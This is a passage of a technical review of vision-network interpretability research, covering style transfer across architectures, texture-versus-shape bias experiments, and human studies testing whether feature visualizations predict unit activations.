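Smoothing considerably helped every network except VGG-19. The workers judged only the resemblance to the painting, so the numbers don't measure how well the photograph's content survived. Wang and colleagues also conclude that architecture matters more than learned weights, but they report no comparison between a trained network and an untrained one.

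The explanation is less certain than the remedy. Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying all activations by a constant below 0.1 also worked, even though this leaves a strong channel as dominant as before. But a factor of 0.1 also reduces the content loss to a hundredth and the style loss to a ten-thousandth, which changes both their balance and the conditions for the optimizer.

Their measure of how peaked the activations are is an entropy computed after a softmax, so it has the same ambiguity. The softmax turns activations of 10 and 1 into shares of 99.99% and 0.01%, but it turns 1 and 0.1 into 71% and 29%, although the ratio is the same. Residual connections do cause trouble, but the harm could come partly from the overall size of the activations. Residual connections also can't be the only cause, because smoothing helped Inception-v3 too, and that network stacks parallel branches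 instead of adding a block's input to its output.

The smoothed ResNet has the same weights as the ordinary one, so its layers must already have contained enough information about the painting's style, which the usual loss and search failed to use. *Is Bigger Always Better?* (An, Ma and Luo, 2023) found more efficient networks with results comparable to VGG-19's. Although a good picture from VGG-19 can show that VGG-19 encodes something, a bad picture from another network doesn't show that the other network fails to encode it, because researchers developed the method on VGG-19.

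### Same architecture, different training

Holding the architecture fixed and changing the training objective gives another control. Adversarial training minimizes the average, over training photographs x with labels y, of

max L(x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the classification error and ε is small.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared standard ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained, or robust, ones. They altered one photograph until its activations in the last layer before the classifier matched those of a second, target photograph. The result often still looked like the starting photograph when they used the standard network, but it came to resemble the target when they used the robust one, even if the target's class was absent from the training data.

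They also limited how much the image could change. The standard network's activations came close to the target's after a small change. The robust network's activations did so only after changes much larger than the ε used in training, so resistance to tiny changes doesn't fully explain the result.

Activation maximization showed the same contrast. Without any image prior, maximizing one unit of the robust network produced the same recognizable patterns from different starting images. These patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019) generated whole images and filled in missing regions using little more than the class scores of one robust network.

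A linear score shows why the gradient becomes more legible. Suppose a fine pattern and a large shape predict the label equally well, but in photographs the pattern typically has a strength of 1 and the shape a strength of 50. To add one point to the score, the pattern needs a weight of 1 and the shape a weight of 0.02. An adversarial change of strength 0.5 can then alter the pattern's contribution by 0.5 points, but the shape's by only 0.01. Adversarial training therefore favours the shape, which leaves less fine noise in the gradient of the score.

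Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness as a prior. The experimenter no longer constrains the image, but still chooses which changes the network must ignore, and chooses ones that people ignore too. The pictures show what the robust network responds to, but they can't be used as a clearer view of what the standard network responds to, because robust training has changed the weights.

### Competing explanations for better style transfer

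Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, replaced a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one and got much better pictures. To keep the comparison fair, he tried several settings for each image and network and picked the best output by hand. The robust network's pictures were close in quality to VGG-19's, with somewhat more noise and grid-like artifacts.

Nakano hypothesized that ResNets rely heavily on patterns that predict labels but mean nothing to people, and that VGG-19 picks up fewer of them. Matching such patterns lowers the loss without making the picture look more like the painting. He noted a problem with this hypothesis himself, which is that VGG networks resist adversarial changes only slightly better than ResNets, and AlexNet, which he believed to be bad at style transfer, resists them better than both.

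In a published reply to Nakano, Ilyas and others reported that AlexNet does transfer style if one uses its early layers. They also argued that the robustness of the layers used for the style loss matters more than that of the final prediction. For a layer f they measured

R(f) = average of max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖.

The ratio divides the largest change in a layer's output that a small change to a photograph can cause by the typical distance between two photographs. A low ratio means the layer is robust. The first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet. When Ilyas and others computed the style loss from one layer at a time, robust layers transferred style and the others mostly didn't. The choice of network mattered little for the content loss, and even a standard ResNet worked well.

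Wang and colleagues object that VGG-19 also works with random weights, so its advantage can't come from the training data. This rules out an explanation based on what VGG-19 learned, but not one based on layer robustness, because R(f) is also defined for untrained layers. The two accounts may describe the same fault, if a few very strong activations make a layer's output easy to disturb. Measuring R(f) before and after removing the residual connections would test that.

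*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) finds that robust networks rely more on larger structures and less on fine texture. This may be another cause, since it would leave the search less room to lower the loss with fine noise.

Robust training is sufficient for legible pictures but not necessary. Nakano points out that a standard network can transfer style if one optimizes the image in a Fourier basis and applies random transformations. He suspects that the transformations destroy meaningless patterns, though they may just make the search easier. Satkiewicz and colleagues (2025) also got legible pictures from a ResNet-50 without robust training, by softening the backward pass. Standard networks therefore contain the information needed for such pictures, and at least some of the difficulty lies in following their gradients.

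### Which claims about depth survive

Texture patterns grow larger with depth even without training. When He and colleagues matched more and more layers of their random-weight VGG, the textures gained larger structures, just as they do with trained weights. Receptive fields widen with depth, which is enough to explain this growth, so it should hold for convolutional networks in general.

Training seems to increase the loss of photographic detail in deep layers. He et al. could reconstruct a photograph accurately from every convolutional and pooling layer of the random network, and could recover rough contours even from the first two fully connected layers. From the last pooling layer of the trained VGG, they rarely recovered even contours. At conv5_1, the random network gave better results after 100 steps than the trained one did after 2,000, and raising the limit to 4,000 steps didn't help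 the trained one.

Selecting the weights doesn't explain this, because purely random weights also outperformed the trained network on the photograph used for that comparison. Training must therefore have discarded the detail or made it much harder to recover. A similar decline occurs in AlexNet, so it isn't specific to VGG-19. However, the robust networks show that how much remains recognizable depends on the training objective.

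The particular objects that appear at deep layers also come from training. Random weights contain no information about dogs or towers, and the ImageNet and places networks produce different objects because they were trained on different photographs.

The idea that style is found in a network's early layers is much less general. In single-layer tests by Ilyas and others, the later layers of VGG and AlexNet failed to transfer style, but the last layer of the robust ResNet transferred it on its own.

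## Whether networks classify by texture or by shape

The classifier trained on VGG-19's pool5 Gram matrices reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, which showed that texture statistics contain class information, but not that the network itself classifies by texture. Feature visualization suggests that networks instead combine edges into parts and parts into objects, and so recognize a cat by its shape. To find out which account is right, researchers have built networks that can't detect overall shape, and have used style transfer to make pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

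### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 by replacing many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. In the resulting BagNets, a unit in the last convolutional layer sees a patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a list of 2,048 features h(p) for each patch p, and the score for class k is an average over all M patches:

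Sₖ = (1/M) Σₚ wₖ·h(p),

where wₖ holds the weights for that class. As with the Gram matrix, the sum over positions discards the arrangement, so the score depends only on which patches occur and how often. With 33-pixel patches, about 15% of the image's width, the correct class was among the top five for 87.6% of validation images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet.

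Because the score is a sum, one can trace it to individual patches. The BagNets often identified the tench, a fish, by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers resemble the arms in the dumbbell pictures, but here the network certainly uses them, because their contribution is part of the score.

BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape, but an ordinary network might still use it. Brendel and Bethge therefore ran two tests on VGG-16. In one, they scrambled photographs with the Gram-matrix texture method. People found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The test favours the network, though, because the method searches for images that match the statistics of a VGG network's activations.

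The other test avoids this problem. If a network only adds up local evidence, covering several distant patches of an image at once should change the class score by the sum of the changes from covering each one alone. This was nearly true for VGG-16 when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from that sum, so they combine information over longer distances.

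### The cue-conflict experiment

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks classify by shape or texture when the two conflict. They first tried black silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognized far less often than people did. But neither looks like anything in ImageNet, so the networks could have failed only because the images were unfamiliar. Style transfer could remove the expected texture while keeping the picture closer to a photograph.

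Geirhos and his co-authors collected 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The textures were skin or fur for animals, and many copies of the same kind of object, such as bottles side by side, for manufactured objects. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classified all of these source pictures correctly. For each of the 16 × 16 pairs of categories, the researchers made five images with the optimization method of Gatys and colleagues, using the object as content and the texture as style. They excluded from the analysis the 80 of these 1,280 images that combined a category with itself.

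Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds (the figure in the appendix; the main text gives 300), followed by a noise mask. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them there was no right or wrong answer and did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images, and a dictionary of categories mapped their 1,000 classes to the 16.

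The score, usually called shape bias, is

shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices),

and ignores every answer that matches neither.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

In a control experiment, ten other people were told to ignore shape and click on the texture, but they still showed a substantial preference for shape. This control used the same icons, short exposure and images, so it can't rule out that one of these favoured shape.

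### Training on stylized photographs

To test whether the preference for texture is built into the architecture, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting. They used Huang and Belongie's one-pass method and a collection of 79,434 paintings. A dog might have the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture no longer helped predict its label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape in 81% of the decisions that matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 22% after training on the original photographs.

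They also trained BagNets on the new pictures to check how much local information was left. The table gives top-5 accuracy. (The values for ordinary BagNets differ slightly from those that Brendel and Bethge published.)

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet | Trained on Stylized-ImageNet, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
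| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Stylization removes much, but not all, of the local information. A network restricted to 33-pixel patches still placed the correct class in its top five 48.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images could therefore have learned partly from small pieces of contour that survive stylization.

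*The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a later experiment that cut photographs into squares and shuffled them. A network trained on Stylized-ImageNet lost accuracy in much the same way as an ordinary one. If it had come to depend on whole outlines, it should have lost more. This suggests that a network can score high on the cue-conflict images without being sensitive to overall shape.

Training on stylized pictures made ResNet-50 more resistant to every distortion that Geirhos and his co-authors tried except blur. A network trained on both stylized and ordinary pictures, then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, was also slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard version (76.7% against 76.1% top-1).

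### Where the preference comes from

Training on Stylized-ImageNet can reverse a network's preference for texture over shape, but the dataset's images don't resemble what people ordinarily see. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for causes of the preference in the ordinary training procedure.

Random cropping during training contributes to the bias toward texture. Standard training shows the network a random rectangle from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. A rectangle that small may show a dog's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and her co-authors trained with central crops only, the shape share of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. It also rose in the three other networks they tested.

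They then added distortions to half of the training images. Each row of the next table includes the changes from the rows above it. The "neither" column is 100% minus the two published shares.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 40.5% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
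| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 44.0% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 44.4% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions on 75% of images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 39.6% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The separate shares matter because a network could raise its shape bias just by getting worse at textures. Here the correct shape answers more than tripled, so the network became better at using shape, at least in these images, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 points.

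The training objective had a smaller effect. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training with labels. But training with labels reached 40.4% when it used SimCLR's alterations, so the alterations account for the difference. Replacing convolutions with attention layers barely changed the shape bias (20.2% against 23.2%).

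The architecture doesn't prevent a network from learning shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters built from small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

Even a network that classifies mainly by texture retains a good deal of information about shape. A linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape in cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, where chance was 6.25%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to recover from later layers. A deep layer can therefore retain the layout that style transfer uses even when the network's label depends mostly on texture.

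### Three objections

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to the cue-conflict images and one to the procedure used with human participants.

The transferred "texture" also contains colour and pieces of shape. One of the images combines a boat with a texture of chairs in which parts of chairs remain visible, so a network that classifies the image as a chair may have detected a chair leg.

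Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the white background, while the shape occupies only the object's area. A convolutional network that pools evidence over all positions therefore receives evidence for the texture from more positions than for the shape. Suppose an object fills 30 of 100 positions. Every position contributes 1 unit of evidence for the texture, and each position on the object also contributes 2 units for the shape. The totals are then 100 for texture and 60 for shape. If the texture covered only the object, the totals would be 30 and 60, and the network's answer would change from texture to shape even though its sensitivity to each cue stayed the same.

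The last objection is that the icons people clicked on resembled silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to match outlines when they were unsure.

Geirhos and his co-authors had run a control experiment in which they cut texture pictures into the outlines of objects and left the background white. People again preferred shape, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than before. The background objection predicts this weaker preference, though a sharp outline against white may also make the shape easier to see.

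### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues argue that a conflict shows which cue wins, whereas the important question is how much a network needs each cue in ordinary photographs. They took 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 categories and weakened one kind of information at a time:

- For global shape, they cut the photograph into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled them.
- For local shape, they did the same with 6 × 6 pieces.
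- For texture, they smoothed the photograph with a bilateral filter.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph. Images again appeared for 200 milliseconds, but participants now chose from an alphabetical list of category names and could also answer "not clear". The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

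| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much from smoothing as from the coarse shuffle, and far more from the fine shuffle. Burgert and his co-authors conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. Both ResNet-50 rows use the same architecture, so the rise from 28% to 62% comes from training, which agrees with Hermann and colleagues. CLIP came closest to people, possibly because it was trained on captions, though it is also much larger than ResNet-50 and uses a different architecture.

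The pattern held beyond the 16 easy categories, across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An average class kept 62% of its accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the fine shuffle, and 88% of the classes depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebra, stone wall and spider's web were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

### How well the removal test holds up

The result depends partly on how one distinguishes local shape from texture. Burgert et al. count repeated patterns and fine surface detail as texture. Geirhos et al. define a texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, and they explicitly allow it to contain local shapes, as the crowd of bottles does. A network that recognizes a flamingo by its beak, wherever the beak appears, relies on local shape by the first definition, but many beaks together could count as a texture by the second.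 Both groups agree that the standard ResNet-50 depends heavily on local information, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

The shuffle also does more than rearrange parts, because it creates false edges where the pieces meet. Consider a network that ignores arrangement completely, like a BagNet. The 6 × 6 pieces are about 37 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel patch seldom fits inside one of them without crossing a border. Counting positions gives the share of patches that remain intact:

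| Patch width | After the 3 × 3 shuffle | After the 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels | 71% | 37% |
| 33 pixels | 44% | 2% |

A network that uses only 33-pixel patches could therefore do fairly well after the coarse shuffle and badly after the fine one, as ResNet-50 did, so the large drop doesn't show that ResNet-50 depends on the arrangement of parts. A patch with a border near its edge may still be useful, so the damage from borders would be smaller than these shares suggest. Running BagNets through the same test would show how much of the drop the borders alone can cause.

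The two treatments also differed in strength. Burgert and his co-authors measured that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffled images also got a perfect score for preserved texture, but the formula caps that score at 1, so it can't reflect any fine detail that the false edges add. They acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture and that shuffling introduces block-like structures.

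Most of the photographs were selected by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them, which may favour pictures with redundant cues. An answer counted only if the network gave the category a probability above one half. Accepting the highest-scoring category instead raised ResNet-50's result for local shape from 28% to 36% and for texture from 80% to 84%, but did not change the order.

### New measurements in 2026

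Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for the unequal strength. They describe every image with hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, and compute how far apart the categories lie:

J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories.

A treatment's damage is 1 − J(treated)/J(original), so if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. They also replaced the shuffle with smooth warping, which creates no borders, and the bilateral filter with ordinary blur. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which shifts the evidence back towards texture.

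This reverses Burgert's ranking. But Jiang and colleagues chose the directions that best separate the categories using the same 800 original images on which they computed J, with up to 512 measurements per image, so some of that separation must be accidental. A treatment could destroy the accidental part without removing anything that identifies a bear or a clock. Blur also weakens edges, so part of the loss it causes may come from shape. Whether texture or shape matters more in ordinary photographs remains unsettled, and the answer may well depend on the treatments one compares.

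The cue-conflict images have problems even as a test of preference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in them. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People can hardly choose a texture they don't recognize, so the 95.9% for people may partly reflect textures that they couldn't identify.

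Kim and colleagues also compared networks' accuracy on these images with that on silhouettes and line drawings. The "shape" in the cue-conflict images behaved like local edges and hardly like a silhouette, and the "texture" also carried some shape. They add that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that is right about shape 8% of the time and texture 2% has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%.

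Their replacement uses 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, test shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, test texture. Each image contains only one cue, and the score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the network's predictions. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, or practically none, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the shape and texture scores come from different categories, which people selected for being recognizable. And because the two cues no longer compete, the test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, which is different from what Geirhos and colleagues measured.

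The shape-bias score can also change without any change to the network's weights. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the cue-conflict images before giving them to a large CLIP-type network. Its shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as the blur increased. They point out that human vision filters out fine detail in a similar way at exposures of around 200 milliseconds. Some of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from differences in their input, and letting people view the images for longer might narrow it.

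These scores provide little information about how networks process whole objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) measured how sensitive 86 networks were to an object's overall configuration, and neither ImageNet accuracy nor the usual measure of shape bias fully explained the differences in sensitivity.

### What the image-making network contributes

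In a cue-conflict image, "shape" means whatever the content layer of VGG-19 preserves, and "texture" means whatever the network's Gram matrices record. Receptive fields at conv5_1 cover 70% of the width of a 224-pixel image, so the "texture" can include an entire chair leg or an elephant's eye. Kim and colleagues measured this leak of shape into texture and found it, as the receptive field size predicts.

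Using VGG-19 to generate the images may also affect some of the tested networks more than others. The optimization makes an image match the Gram matrices of elephant skin in VGG-19, so in a close relative such as VGG-16, the image is likely to produce much the same responses as an elephant. VGG-16 did choose texture more often than the other three networks, but four networks are too few to establish a pattern, and ResNet-50, which has a very different architecture, chose texture almost as often.

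Stylized-ImageNet only partly avoids this problem. Geirhos and colleagues made the training images with Huang and Belongie's method and the test images with a different one, so that their result wouldn't depend on a single technique. But both methods use features from VGG-19, so the training and test images share a definition of style. A network trained to ignore variation in style under that definition should do well on a test that uses it.

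One could measure this influence by making the same 1,280 combinations with several networks, including an untrained one, since random weights can also transfer style. If VGG-16 classified by texture much less often on images made with another network, part of its 82.8% texture share would be due to the use of VGG-19 to make the original images. If the shares hardly changed, one could more safely attribute the texture bias to the networks being tested.

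## Whether the images predict how a network behaves

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Predicting that response is therefore a stricter test of an optimized image than judging whether the image looks convincing. The curve detectors passed a test of this kind, but they are only ten units and an easy case. For units in general, the best evidence comes from experiments in which people study the images and then predict the units' responses.

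### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could predict which images activate a given channel of Inception-V1. In each trial, the participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. The participant then saw two new ImageNet photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's activations, and picked the one they thought activates it strongly. The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or images optimized with the method of *Feature Visualization*.

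People who saw no reference images did little better than guessing, which would be correct half the time. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points.

| Reference images | Accuracy with optimized images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
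| one strong image, second experiment | 65% | 73% |

The optimized images clearly helped, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, helped more. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this formula, participants in the first experiment guessed in 36% of the trials with optimized images and in 16% of those with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

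Inexperience doesn't explain the difference, since people familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Nor did it help much to use channels that the creators of *Feature Visualization* had picked out as easy to interpret. (With so few participants, though, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of either.)

Photographs may have an unfair advantage because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images, which is reasonable if the goal is prediction. But a participant can choose correctly without knowing what causes the response. For example, someone who mistakes a grass channel for a dog channel will still pick the next photograph of a dog on grass.

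### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

The main argument for using optimized images instead of photographs was that they separate what causes a channel to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies, covering a square 90 pixels wide in each, about 16% of a standard input. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more strongly. Someone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's head and not to grass should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

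The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of the main experiment's five conditions. One group saw no reference images and was right 60% of the time. The group that saw nine optimized images was right 67% of the time (68% in the paper's abstract). The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, and scored 66% to 67%. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the recruited participants.

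Simple rules did nearly as well without any information about the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gave 63% accuracy, as did choosing the copy whose covered region had less contrast. The optimized images therefore improved accuracy by only about four points over simply assuming that channels respond to prominent objects.

The results don't support the claim that optimized images are better at showing causes. The images may still contain causal information, because the task may have been too hard for any reference image to help much. The squares had a fixed size and shape, and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. If even a perfect description of a channel would have given only 70% accuracy, the experiment couldn't have shown much difference between a good description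 and a mediocre one.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used Inception-V1. Larger networks might have more readable units, because they have more channels and so fewer features have to share each one. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks, including Inception-V1, several ResNets and two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them with attention layers. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all their quality checks.

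With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network, and neither more parameters nor more training data improved it. The newest architectures did slightly worse than Inception-V1. Photographs helped more than optimized images in every network for which Zimmermann and colleagues tested both. They made no optimized images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method for making them.

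The optimized images of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more useful than those of a standard one, which suggests that they are more informative as well as more legible. But they were still far less useful than photographs.

Inception-V1 may have had an advantage in the comparison of optimized images, because researchers developed the method on that network. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and how strongly the method favored diverse images for each network, but they couldn't revisit every other choice. The comparison using photographs doesn't have this problem, and it showed no benefit from scale either.

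A layer's depth was mostly a poor guide to how well people could predict its units from photographs. The exceptions were two networks trained to match pictures with captions, whose later layers were easier to predict. So deeper units generally prefer more complex patterns, but they aren't usually harder to understand.

All these accuracies come from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the dataset. In tests on a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on captions, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of activations and the corresponding low end. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more strongly than almost all the others, though some 13,000 of the 1.3 million photographs activate it more strongly still. Even so, accuracy fell close to 50%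 with optimized images, and it also fell sharply when photographs were used in their place.

This limits what one can conclude from the 82% in the first experiment. People who have seen the optimized images can often recognize a unit's most extreme photographs, but they learn little about its response to those that are merely strong. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations taper off smoothly towards the extreme, so the difference isn't explained by the strong photographs belonging to a separate group.

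### Comparing activations along the way

When people predict a network's behavior wrongly from an image, the image may be misleading or they may have misread it, and an experiment with human viewers can't distinguish the two. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) instead directly compares the activations that optimized images and photographs produce. If an optimized image for the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate many of the same units as those photographs in the layers before the last.

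Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the activations in a layer from weakest to strongest for each of two images and compares the two orders. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. They scaled the result as

score = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_opt is the average correlation between a class's optimized image and photographs of that class, r_same the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer r_same is 0.50, r_diff is 0.30 and r_opt is 0.32. The score is then 0.1, so the optimized cat is hardly more like a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an airplane is.

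The score was roughly zero in the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers and increased only in the last third. Some increase is unavoidable, because the optimization ends only once the image strongly activates the class unit in the last layer. The strength of the activations doesn't explain the low scores, since making all the activations in a layer ten times larger leaves their order unchanged. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

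These class images are almost the opposite of late-stage metamers. People can recognize the object in them, but most layers respond to them quite differently than to a photograph of the object.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it covers only units in the last layer, the only layer where researchers know in advance what each unit should respond to. An image optimized for a channel in module 3b passes through far fewer layers, and the curve detectors in that module respond to real curves much as their images suggest.

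A good optimized image should also score below 1, because it leaves out the backgrounds that photographs of a class share. Geirhos and colleagues accept that differences in early layers may not matter much either. But some of the layers that score near zero supposedly detect patterns and parts of objects. If an optimized cat works by showing cat parts, it should activate the units in those layers more than an airplane does.

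Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading but it still behaves essentially normally on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

The same paper contains a theorem about how much the most and least activating images can reveal even if the search finds them perfectly. Imagine a graph of a unit's activation against a single input x, such as the brightness of a one-pixel image. The activation is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0, and highest at x = 1, where it is 1. Many curves fit this description, including these three:

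| x | Steady rise | Late rise | Early rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knows only the two ends of the curve can't tell whether the activation at x = 0.5 is near the minimum or the maximum. The safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by almost 0.5 for the second and third curves. Knowing that the curve always rises, or that it consists of straight pieces, doesn't help, because all three curves have both properties.

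Geirhos and colleagues prove this for much more general functions. Whatever rule one uses to turn the two images and their activations into predictions, some function in the same class has the same two images and defeats the rule. Its largest prediction error is at least half the distance between minimum and maximum, so the rule does no better than always guessing the midpoint. They also consider an easier question, which is whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum:

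| What one knows about the function | Can one predict the activation? | Can one tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no |
| it is a neural network, trained or not | no | no |
| it consists of linear pieces, always rises, or is convex | no | no |
| its steepness has a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
| it is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | no | no |
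| it is linear plus a constant, with one input | yes | yes |
| it is constant | yes | yes |

Optimized images can fail to predict a unit's response to other images even when the unit is linear. For example, a unit might compute w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂ from an image with two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), for some w between 0 and 1. Its activation is lowest for two black pixels and highest for two white ones, whatever w is. If the first pixel is white and the second is black, the activation is w, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. A reader can tell from the optimized image that both weights are positive, but not how large they are.

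This result depends on limiting each pixel separately. Erhan and colleagues instead limited the norm of the whole image. Under that limit, the image that most activates a linear unit is proportional to the unit's weights, and that image, together with the unit's highest and lowest activations, determines the function completely.

The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that misleading functions exist but not that training often produces them. People reached 82% with optimized images, so actual units must be more regular than the theorem assumes. The same reasoning applies to photographs, because if nothing else is known about a function, its values at nine photographs don't determine its value at a tenth. The theorem is therefore a reason to test predictions, but not to prefer photographs to optimized images.

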